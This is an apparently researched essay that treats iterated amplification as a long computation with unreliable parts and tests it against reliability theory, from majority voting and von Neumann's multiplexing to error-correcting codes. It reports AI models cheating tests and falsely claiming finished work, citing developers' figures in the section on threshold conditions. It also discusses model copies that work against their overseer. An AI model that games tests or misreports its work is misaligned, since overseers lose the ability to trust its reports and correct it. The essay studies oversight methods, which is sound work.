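# Fault-tolerance threshold theorems as a model for safe iterated amplification

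## Iterated amplification and how its errors multiply

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to do tasks that are too big for any person to do or to judge. Many copies of a weak system work on a task together under a person's direction. A new system then learns to give the group's answer on its own, and the trainers repeat both steps with the new system. Threshold theorems come from the study of computation with unreliable parts, which began with John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). The theorems show that a computer whose parts sometimes fail can still run arbitrarily long computations, so long as each part fails rarely enough and the failures are of the right kind. They are relevant to iterated amplification because an amplified system is also a long computation with unreliable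 parts, in this case AI models.

### Splitting a question and learning the answer

Machine learning needs a training signal, some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A program can supply the signal for Go and a person can supply it for labelling pictures, but nobody can supply it for designing a city's transit system, because one person cannot take in all the considerations and the real results take years to arrive. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe how developers in such cases often pick a stand-in that they can measure, such as user-reported satisfaction. A system that optimises the stand-in hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their alternative, iterated amplification, builds the signal up from smaller questions that people can handle.

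Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example of splitting a question into easier ones. A person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and has a question-answering system that does not know. The person asks it three easier questions and learns that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that it dissolves two kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt, which the system could not have worked out alone. Capability amplification combines many copies of a weak agent in this way to make a stronger, slower one.

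The stronger agent needs several model calls and some of a person's time for every answer. Distillation trains the model to answer in a single call. The trainers run the person-plus-copies group on many questions, then train the model to produce the group's final answer directly from each question, without the sub-questions. A model that has learned the solubility answer this way can give it in one call, so that answer can serve as a sub-answer to a harder question. The trainers then form a new group from copies of the improved model and repeat the process.

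Each round needs only one level of splitting, because earlier rounds have already trained the model to do the work of the lower levels. Christiano and colleagues also reduce human effort by training a second model to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. This imitator can then generate most of the training data. Here, "overseer" means the human, or the human helped by model copies, whose answers or judgements train the next model.

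*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes what the version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation would produce if every distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever. Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of the same person with assistants of their own, and so on down. Nobody could run such an enormous tree of humans, but it is appealing as an ideal because it contains only humans, so whatever intelligence it has ought to come from people doing things that people understand. The overview grants that the humans in the tree might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

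### How errors grow when nothing corrects them

In reliability engineering, a component is the smallest unit that can fail, which in an amplified system is one model call. A fault is a component giving a wrong output on one occasion, and the error rate, ε, is the probability of a fault.

In the salt example, if the model had answered 3,600 grams instead of the correct 360, the person would have concluded that salt is more soluble than sugar. Nothing in the procedure would have flagged the mistake, since the person asked because they did not know the answer. An answer of 36 grams would have exaggerated the ratio but left the ranking intact, so a bad sub-answer does not always ruin the result. If we assume for now that it does, and that a person relies on ten sub-answers, each independently wrong 1% of the time, then the result is right only when all ten are right, which has probability 0.99^10,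 or about 90%. The group can do more than any one of its members, but under these assumptions it is wrong about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as a single member.

Now let each sub-question have sub-questions of its own. Call the number of sub-questions per question b (the fan-out) and the number of levels d (the depth). The tree has b^d elementary questions at the bottom, and the probability that at least one of them goes wrong is

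1 − (1 − ε)^(b^d).

With ε at one in a million and a fan-out of ten, the formula gives these values:

| Depth | Elementary questions | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | over 99.9% |

The formula understates the risk of failure because it assumes that the calls higher up the tree, which combine the sub-answers, never fail. If they fail at the same rate, the figure at depth six is 67%.

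Errors also multiply when each round splits the question only one level. If the model at one round is wrong with probability p, the group that uses b of its answers is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b, which is close to b times p while p is small. If the next model copies the group exactly, including its errors, it has the same error rate. Six rounds then give the same 63% error rate as a tree of depth six. Real distillation may raise the rate by adding new mistakes, or lower it if training averages out random ones.

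The 63% figure also assumes that faults are independent. Without that assumption, we can say only that the chance of failure is at most the number of components times ε. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for a model that reasons in steps. A process of at most L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the error at each step is at most δ/L, however the steps depend on one another. By this bound, keeping a million-step process to a 1% chance of failure requires a per-step error of at most one in a hundred million. Correlation between faults can help an uncorrected tree, because if the faults all fall in the same few runs, the other runs have none. It does harm only when someone uses extra copies as a check.

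Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five toy algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in the human's role. In one, the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a fixed shuffle. The program splits the question roughly in half (to shuffle 32 times, shuffle 16 times and then 16 more), so the hardest cases take five levels. Accuracy fell at both steps of the loop. The model was always less accurate than the group it imitated, and the group was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because several sub-answers had to be right at once. These losses were small, and on all five problems the method learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on the true answers.

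That is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The trees were shallow, every question had an exact answer, and the splitting programs made no mistakes. Some of the splitting programs also contained checks. For instance, the program for finding the shortest path through a network collected two candidates for the first step, threw out any that was not next to the starting point, and kept the better one.

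The growth is clearer in chains of language-model calls. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far a fault spreads down such a chain, using Anthropic's Claude models. For silent errors, where an output looks fine but is wrong in meaning, the average spread rose from 0.93 at a depth of three to 4.67 at a depth of seven. Faults in tool calls did not spread at all, presumably because a failed tool call is visible immediately. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for software that coordinates model calls, has a rule that splitting a task can only reduce reliability unless something verifies the result at each boundary, so its planner leaves a task whole when it cannot check the pieces. This is a bit too strong as a general claim, because the pieces are usually easier than the whole and a model may fail on them much less often. The solubility question, for example, went from no answer to a good one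 when it was split. But further splitting eventually stops making the pieces easier, while the number of pieces keeps growing.

### Why one bad sub-answer matters

Errors matter more in the tasks that motivate iterated amplification than they do for salt and sugar. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the defence of a computer network as its example. A person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and the splitting continues until the questions are as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. A wrong "no" to one such question can leave the whole network open to attack. A model copy that occasionally works against its overseer can do more harm than one that is only mistaken, because its reply can contain advice that steers every answer built on it. Distillation then turns those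 answers into training data.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's programme that he endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, addresses the objection that small losses in imitation might be tolerable for one round but not for a hundred. It replies that imitation mainly serves to get each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from further training, in which the overseer questions the model about its reasoning and penalises anything subversive. The FAQ also concedes that an instruction passed through a hundred layers of delegation would arrive badly distorted. The hoped-for safeguard is what Christiano calls corrigibility, roughly a standing caution that leads an assistant to check with its overseer whenever it is unsure.

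These hopes are reasonable, but the questioning also relies on model copies, whose judgements can also be wrong. The FAQ therefore lists two further requirements. Reliability amplification combines agents that usually behave well into a group that misbehaves less often than any one of them. Security amplification combines agents into a group that is harder to corrupt with a chosen input than any one of them.

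The same structure has since appeared in plans that do not use iterated amplification as such. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a leading proposal in which copies of one AI agent, Agent N, help human researchers establish that its successor, Agent N+1, is safe to deploy. Agent N+1 then helps vet Agent N+2, so later stages build on any error that goes unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the usual scientific remedy of finding and fixing mistakes later is not available, because by then a dangerous system may already be in use.

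### What a threshold theorem promises, and on what terms

Reliability amplification has a precedent in computing. *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) gives a typical statement of the problem: given a system that performs some computation with a nonzero probability of error, design another that performs the same computation reliably using only the same types of component.

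Under a threshold theorem, there is an error rate above zero, the threshold, that does not depend on how long the computation is. If every component fails less often than that, and the faults meet certain conditions, then any computation has a redundant version, made of the same faulty components, whose final output is very probably right. Above the threshold, added redundancy stops helping. The redundant version relies on correction steps, such as majority votes, that compare several copies of a value and restore the correct one. These steps have to run throughout the computation because, as Gács (1986) puts it, information stored anywhere during the computation decays and needs active maintenance, so a single check at the end would come too late. Christiano has proposed a correction step for amplification, in which copies confer and then vote.

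The conditions vary from theorem to theorem. These are the ones to test against AI models:

1. Faults are independent of one another, or nearly so.
2. The error rate stays below one bound at every place in the computation and on every input.
3. Nobody chooses where, when or how the components fail.
4. Each signal has a definite correct value.
5. The correction step consists of faulty components too, and the guarantee has to hold regardless.
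6. After one round of correction, the errors that remain still satisfy the same assumptions.

Most of the benefit of majority voting comes from the independence of the copies' errors. If three independent copies are each wrong 1% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If the copies always fail together, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single copy. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to be more correlated than human research, since the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

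The second condition looks no safer. An average error rate is a poor guide to the worst inputs. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. If a model fails on nearly every attempt at some question, asking more copies of it makes matters worse, because the vote settles on the wrong answer.

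As for the third, faults can be badly placed even without an adversary. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, which are close to the ones an adversary would have picked.

Unlike a logic gate, whose correct output is either 0 or 1, the transit question has no single correct answer, because comparing two designs means deciding how to weigh one group's convenience against another's costs. Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing oversight schemes, including iterated amplification, assume that a single human can judge every subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will disagree on some subtasks.

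The last two conditions concern the loop itself. If the voters are copies of the model being corrected, they may share the blind spot that caused the fault. Mistakes that most copies make are then more likely to survive the vote, and distillation trains the next model on them. An error that some copies made once can therefore become one that every copy in the next round has learned.

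## Theorems for circuits whose gates fail independently

The simplest correction step runs three copies of a component on the same input and takes the majority of their outputs. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three are, which has probability ε³. The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, so voting cuts an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%, as long as the voter never fails.

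Voting helps only if the copies are right more often than not, and it helps most when they are already good. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) considers a computer with a 37% chance of finishing its mission without a breakdown. By the paper's formula, running three such computers with a single vote at the end lowers the chance to 31%. Splitting the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting after every module raises it to 95%, because a single module is more than 98% reliable. If model calls behave like modules, voting on each small sub-answer should work better than voting only on the final answer, which may come too late to help.

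Real voting circuits also fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk gave them a 0.1% chance of failing and triplicated them as well. The computer then needed 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original hardware to reach 95% reliability. Reliability peaked at 98.8%, with roughly 1,000 modules and six times the original hardware. Beyond that, extra voters cause more failures than they prevent, and with enough of them the machine is almost certain to fail.

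### When the voter fails as often as everything else

Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this difficulty to the question of who will watch the watchman. The parts that take the majority vote are also unreliable, so the designer needs several votes, then votes on those votes, and so on. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann worked out the outcome of this process when the voter is a gate with the same error rate ε as every other gate.

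Suppose the voter's three inputs should all carry the same value, and each is independently wrong with probability x. The majority of the inputs is then wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, which we can call Θ. A fault flips the voter's output. The output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or if the majority is right and the voter fails, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). The sum gives the new error rate:

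x' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

In a long series of votes, each x' becomes the next x. Where the series ends up depends on the fixed points, the values for which x' equals x. One of them is always x = 1/2, since a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic (1 − 2ε)x² − (1 − 2ε)x + ε = 0, whose roots are

x = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε is below 1/6, the lower root is stable, so repeated voting moves any error rate below 1/2 towards it. For small ε this root is about ε + 3ε², so gates that fail 1% of the time hold a value at an error rate of about 1.03%. As ε rises to 1/6, the lower root rises to 1/2. Above 1/6 the two roots are no longer real, and voting moves every error rate towards 1/2.

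The value 1/6 comes from two effects on the right answer's lead over the wrong one. When that lead is small, a faultless vote multiplies it by 3/2, and the voter's own faults multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2ε) is greater than one, which requires ε to be less than 1/6.

Here is what happens to a signal that starts out wrong 30% of the time, with gates on either side of the threshold:

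| Votes in a row | Gates fail 10% of the time | Gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 44.3% |
| Limit | 14.6% | 50.0% |

Every vote needs three independent inputs, each the result of an earlier vote, so ten successive rounds of voting use 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies of the original signal. With the worse gates, the voting makes the signal less reliable despite all those copies.

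### Computing as well as voting

A gate failure rate below 1/6 is low enough to hold a value steady. A computer also has to combine different values, and a gate that does this gives no protection against errors in its inputs. In the worst case its output is wrong with probability ε + 3x, since a fault in the gate or an error in any of its three inputs can make the output wrong.

Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes, each of which had to undo the damage from one computing step. His construction meets this requirement only if ε is below 0.0073, far less than 1/6. When ε is 0.0041, it keeps the error rate of every output at or below 2%. The number of gates roughly triples with each layer of the original circuit, so a circuit 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than von Neumann's estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

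Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, gives an example that alternates computation and correction, using gates that work 98.4% of the time. A computing step takes signals that are right 95.6% of the time and produces one that is right 90% of the time, and a correcting step restores the 95.6%. The computation takes about twice as long as it would with perfect gates, whatever its length. With better gates the slowdown shrinks towards nothing, because one correcting step can serve several computing steps. With worse gates each computing step needs more correction, and the slowdown grows without limit as the gate error rate approaches 9.5%, so a component just under a threshold is of little practical use.

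### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's other construction, multiplexing, avoids the repeated tripling. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same value. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate becomes N gates, each taking one wire from every input bundle.

He did the calculations for Sheffer-stroke gates (now usually called NAND gates), which have two inputs and output a 0 only when both are 1. Suppose two bundles should both carry a 1, and 5% of the wires in each are wrong. The output should be a 0, but a gate outputs a 1 whenever either of its inputs is wrong, so after a single step about 9.75% of the output wires are wrong, which is above the 7% limit.

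A "restoring organ" then repairs the bundle. It consists of two more layers of the same gates, and both inputs of each gate now come from the same bundle. If a fraction α of the wires carry a 1, then a fraction 1 − α² do after one layer. The second layer turns the values the right way up again and leaves a fraction

1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

With perfect gates, this reduces the share of wrong wires from 9.75% to 1.9%. If the gates fail 0.5% of the time, the computing step leaves about 10.2% of the wires wrong, and the restoring organ cuts that to about 3.5%. The next computing step therefore starts with fewer wrong wires than the initial 5%.

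The α² in this formula is correct only if the two wires that meet at a gate are wrong independently of each other. This can easily fail, because each wire has to split in two to supply enough inputs, and the two halves always agree. If both halves went to the same gate, the gate would be comparing a wire with itself. Von Neumann therefore put a random permutation, a fixed but scrambled wiring pattern, in front of each layer to bring together wires with different histories. He described a memory without one, in which every output wire leads straight back to its own input. The bundle is then N separate loops, and a loop that goes wrong stays wrong until another fault flips it back. He thought most complicated permutations would work and suggested a particular one, but he did not prove that it works.

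Model copies that have all read the same faulty sub-answer are like halves of one wire.

Multiplexing can tolerate gate error rates up to 0.0107. At or above that value, the chance of a malfunction stays above some fixed level no matter how large the bundles are. For a gate error rate of 1/200, von Neumann gave these figures for one multiplexed operation:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of a malfunction |
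|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The 2010 edition of the lectures recalculates these values and finds them somewhat low, by a factor of about three in the last row, but the correction makes little difference to the conclusions.

Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so the probability that any one operation malfunctions must be no more than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Reaching that rate requires bundles of 14,000 wires. The construction replaces each gate with three gates for every wire in a bundle, so each tube becomes about 42,000 tubes. Shannon put the redundancy at 60,000 to 1 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to bundles of about 20,000 wires. Von Neumann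 concluded that the technique was impractical with the components of his day, though perhaps not for something built on the scale of neurons.

### The exact threshold for formulas

The limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 apply to particular designs, and a better design might have a higher limit. Mathematicians have found the exact limit for one type of circuit, the formula, in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. This makes the circuit a tree with the answer at its root, the same shape as the tree of sub-questions in iterated amplification.

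Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas made of three-input gates. Below it, every Boolean function (one whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1) has a reliable formula. At or above it, some functions have none, even if the designer may use gates that compute anything at all. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

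½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For k = 3 this gives 1/6. For k = 5 it gives 7/30, or about 23.3%, and for k = 7 about 27.1%. As k grows the threshold approaches 1/2, with a gap of roughly 0.63/√k. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, also generalises the majority analysis to gates of any order. These figures hold ε fixed while k grows, which flatters large gates, since a gate with more inputs is usually harder to build and may fail more often.

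Evans and Schulman begin their proof of impossibility with the problem of preserving one bit through many layers of gates. They show that at or above the threshold, no k-input gate preserves the bit better than a majority gate, and that even a majority gate's output is less reliable than its inputs. In a formula for a function of many variables, at least one variable has to pass through many gates to reach the root, and by then its value is hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

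In this theorem, "reliable" means only that the output is right with some fixed probability above one half, for every function and input. The theorem covers only gates with an odd number of inputs. Two-input gates have a separate noise bound, which Unger (2010) studied. General circuits, which can send one gate's output to many places, might also tolerate more noise than formulas. An earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable circuits once ε reaches ½ − 1/(2√k), or about 21.1% for three-input gates. Since every formula is also a circuit, the limit for three-input circuits is between the formula limit of 16.7% and 21.1%.

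The assumption that matters most for AI models is that every gate fails with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller, who call such gates "reliably unreliable", use a construction that brings every corrected signal close to one known error rate, and a gate that fails less often than expected can disrupt this. If ε is only an upper limit on the error rate, their results place the threshold for three-input formulas between 8.4% and 16.7%. Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic because a component's chance of failing may depend on its inputs and history, and may differ between components. Nobody knows a model's exact error rate on each sub-question, so 8.4% is the safer figure to apply to models, though it still assumes independent faults.

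### How much redundancy a long computation needs

Von Neumann's bundles are enormous, but their size grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of operations. He estimated the bundle size needed for a nervous system with 10¹³ parts to go 10,000 years between serious errors. This involves about two trillion times as many operations as the eight-hour computer run, but the bundle size only doubles, from 14,000 to 28,000.

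If a circuit needs L perfect gates, this reasoning suggests that a reliable version needs at most a constant times L log L noisy ones. Going from a million gates to a trillion therefore roughly doubles the redundancy each gate needs. Pippenger notes that the original argument was heuristic and credits the rigorous proof to Dobrushin and Ortyukov's *Upper Bound on the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements* (1977).

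Some functions need that much. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so misreading any single input makes the answer wrong. Dobrushin and Ortyukov also published the original proof for parity, in *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements* (1977). Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two doubtful steps in that proof and published a different one in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991).

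The lower bound for parity comes from treating part of each gate's unreliability as noise on its input wires. Suppose each input reaches the circuit over m wires, and each wire is wrong with probability δ. All m wires are wrong with probability δ^m, and then no circuit can recover that input. With a million inputs, a δ of 1% and two wires per input, about 100 inputs are lost. The computed parity is right only if the number of misread inputs is even, which is close to a coin toss. To keep the expected number of lost inputs small, m has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved a similar bound for every Boolean function. If, for some setting of the inputs, changing any one of s inputs would change the output, a reliable circuit needs at least on the order of s log s gates.

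*On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that for almost all Boolean functions, in a certain sense, noise raises the number of gates needed by at most a constant factor. This is consistent with the lower bounds because a typical function of n inputs needs around 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise, so the extra n log n gates needed to read the inputs reliably are negligible in comparison.

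Logarithmic overhead would help iterated amplification, because a tree with a thousand times as many model calls would need only modestly more copies per call. But this holds only for faults that a majority vote among the copies can correct.

### Correction with no outside controller

Multiplexing also assumes that the wiring pattern never fails, but the pattern needs long wires, which are more likely to break than short ones. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, removed this dependence. A cellular automaton is an array of identical cells, each of which updates its state at every time step by a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of its near neighbours. In his version the cells form a single line, and any cell can break the rule at any step with some small probability. No cell has a built-in special job, so whatever organisation corrects the errors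 exists only in the cells' states, which faults can also damage.

An obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, corrects a single wrong cell but not two adjacent ones. Each cell in the pair has one wrong neighbour, so the wrong value has a majority in both places and the pair persists. If cells fail with probability p, new pairs appear at a rate of around p², and the original contents are lost after about 1/p² steps. If p is one in a thousand, that is about a million steps, and a longer line does not help. Gács notes that mathematicians expected to prove that this rule fails but had not fully done so.

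In two dimensions, a simple rule does work. Andrei Toom, who built the first stable automata of this kind, had each cell adopt the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. The cell at the north-east corner of a patch of errors has two correct neighbours, so it flips back, and the patch shrinks from that corner. Gács and Reif (1988) used this idea in a simple design for reliable computation that stores each symbol by repeating it and runs without delay.

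A line has no corners, so cells must work together over longer distances to correct errors. Gács grouped the cells into blocks. The cells in a block take on different roles and together simulate one larger, slower cell of the same automaton. These simulated cells also form blocks that simulate larger cells, and this continues for as many levels as the computation needs. Occasionally a burst of faults damages a block more than its own cells can repair. At the next level up, that block is one faulty cell, and the same rule repairs it from its neighbours. Such bursts are much rarer than single faults, so each level has fewer errors to correct than the one below.

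The extra space and time both grow as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. An earlier one-dimensional design by Boris Tsirelson arranged three kinds of component according to a plan immune to errors, and Gács showed that the plan is unnecessary. His design still needs outside help to encode the input correctly at the start, decode the result at the end, and keep all the cells updating in step.

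All of Gács's levels of blocks follow a fixed rule that faults cannot change. A fault alters a cell's state, but the cell follows the same rule again on the next step. Distillation lacks this protection because the next model also learns from the faults. This difference is important if the levels are used as a model for rounds of amplification, with each round made of groups from the round below.

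The error rates these automata provably tolerate are also very small. Gács and Reif call their own lower bound "ridiculously small". The automaton might well survive more noise than the proof can establish, but the theorem shows only that reliable computation is possible and gives engineers no usable target.

### What errors can and cannot do in the long run

Von Neumann calculated how fast a stored bit decays without correction in a loop that passes it repeatedly through a gate. Each pass multiplies the difference between the bit's probability of being correct and one half by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.5%, the bit is wrong about 32% of the time after 100 passes and is practically random after 1,000. With correction, the error rate settles at a level that depends on the gates, however long the computation runs.

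If the answer comes out on a single wire, the probability of a wrong answer cannot be lower than ε, because the last gate fails with probability ε even if every earlier gate worked. Dobrushin and Ortyukov came close to this limit with circuits whose output error is near ε. So if gates fail 1% of the time, a very long computation can give an answer that is wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time, but no amount of redundancy will reduce that error rate to 0.1%.

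Multiplexing achieves an error rate below ε by leaving the answer as a bundle of wires. Someone then has to count the wires without making a mistake, because using a faulty gate to reduce the bundle to one wire brings the error rate back up to ε. The same tradeoff applies to an amplified AI system. If one model call writes the final answer, the system fails at least as often as that call does. A lower failure rate requires a person or an ordinary program to compare many final answers, which is much easier when the answers are numbers than when they are transit plans.

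Any one machine will also fail eventually, because a bundle of fixed size has some chance of malfunctioning at every step. The theorems guarantee that for any finite length of computation, some amount of redundancy is enough, without any improvement in the gates. Gács points out that n unreliable cells cannot hold even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n. That limit still allows very long computations. By von Neumann's figures, doubling a bundle from 10,000 wires to 20,000 makes a malfunction hundreds of millions of times rarer.

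## Error-correcting codes and the quantum threshold theorem

Storing a bit as three copies is a simple error-correcting code. A code is a set of permitted strings, called codewords, chosen to differ from one another in several positions. Its minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. A decoder replaces a damaged string with the nearest codeword, the one that differs from it in the fewest positions. This restores the original whenever at most (d − 1)/2 symbols, rounded down, are wrong. The three-copy code has the codewords 000 and 111, so d is 3 and the code corrects one error, while a code with d = 5 corrects two.

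The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses where the errors fall, as long as there are few enough errors. Errors are easier to repair when their positions are known. A code of distance d can fill in up to d − 1 missing symbols, about twice the number of errors it can correct when their positions are unknown.

The Hamming code can correct any single error, as threefold repetition can, but it encodes four bits in seven instead of twelve. It uses three parity checks, each of which tests whether a particular group of four bits contains an even number of 1s. Each of the seven bits belongs to a different combination of the three groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies which bit is wrong.

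Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), found the limit on how efficient such codes can be. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability ε, its capacity is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

message bits per transmitted bit. At any rate below C, long enough codes make the chance of a decoding error as small as the sender likes. At rates above C, no code can. For ε = 1% the capacity is about 0.92, so a million-bit message needs only about 1.09 million transmitted bits. Sending every bit three times takes three million and still leaves about 300 bits wrong.

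Shannon's theorem is about protecting a message in transit. It assumes that the encoder and decoder never fail, and the message only has to arrive unchanged. In a computer made of faulty gates, the decoder can fail too, and the data have to change at every step.

### Memories made entirely of faulty parts

Taylor dropped the assumption of a perfect decoder in two 1968 papers, *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* and *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components*. He designed memories in which both the storage cells and the correcting circuits can fail, and showed that for certain fixed amounts of redundancy the chance of losing the data can still be made arbitrarily small. Such a memory needs only a constant number of parts per stored bit, however many bits it holds.

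The design relies on low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. A small circuit can therefore correct each bit, for instance by flipping it when most of its checks fail. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2025) explains that the depth of these circuits does not grow with the size of the memory. A fault in one of them can do only limited damage before the next round of correction. The stored string is rarely a perfect codeword, but it stays close enough to the right one for the data to be recoverable.

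Taylor's analysis assumes that parts fail independently and that errors in different bits stay independent during correction. The second assumption means treating the network of bits and checks as if it had no loops, according to *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (2007). In a network with loops, a wrong bit could cause errors in its neighbours that would then count as separate evidence when that bit is corrected. Von Neumann scrambled his wires to avoid the same problem. The exact storage capacity of such memories, the counterpart of Shannon's C, was still an open problem forty years after Taylor's work, according to *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008).

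A computer, unlike a memory, has to operate on encoded data without decoding it first, because a decoded value has no protection against errors. Physicists worked out in great detail how to do this for quantum computers, whose parts are much less reliable than transistors.

### Finding an error without reading the data

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of 0 and 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. This rules out ordinary voting, which requires reading the copies.

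No device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copied |0⟩ to |00⟩ and |1⟩ to |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the device would turn |0⟩ + |1⟩ into |00⟩ + |11⟩. Two copies of |0⟩ + |1⟩ would be |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩, which is a different state.

A quantum code instead spreads one qubit over several. Gottesman (2009), in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, begins with a nine-qubit code whose inner layer turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. The machine then measures whether neighbouring qubits agree, without measuring any qubit's value. The answers, called the syndrome, locate a single flipped qubit:

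| First and second agree | Second and third agree | Flipped qubit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | First |
| No | No | Second |
| Yes | No | Third |

Neither answer carries any information about α or β, so the superposition survives. Qubits can also undergo phase flips, which change α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ to α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The nine-qubit code groups its qubits in threes and compares the signs of the groups to find these errors. It has distance 3 and corrects any error on a single qubit.

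Many quantum errors are small drifts, such as when a control pulse rotates the phase slightly too far. Measuring the syndrome turns a drift into either no error or a full flip, which the code can correct. If the phase is off by an angle θ, the probability of a flip is sin²(θ/2), or 0.25% for a tenth of a radian. Written answers have no equivalent measurement that would turn a model's slightly slanted transit plan into either a sound plan or an obviously bad one.

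### Keeping one fault from becoming many errors

In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill distinguish a fault, which is a failed operation, from an error, which is the resulting damage to a qubit. A single fault can cause many errors. The obvious way to measure a syndrome is to let one helper qubit interact with each data qubit in turn. If the helper goes wrong early, it can damage every data qubit it touches afterwards, and a code that corrects only one error can't repair that damage.

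Peter Shor's remedy uses a separate helper qubit for each data qubit. The machine prepares the helpers as a group, tests them, and discards them all if they fail. A single fault can still give a wrong reading, so the machine measures the syndrome several times and acts on the consensus.

A gadget is a circuit that performs one operation on encoded data. Suppose the code corrects t errors, the gadget's input has r errors, and s faults occur in the gadget itself. Gottesman defines the gadget as fault-tolerant if, whenever r + s is at most t, it performs the right operation and leaves no more than r + s errors in any block of qubits. A correction step must also bring its output within s errors of some codeword, however damaged its input is, as long as the number of faults in the step, s, is at most t. This may be the wrong codeword, but the next step can still treat the output as valid data.

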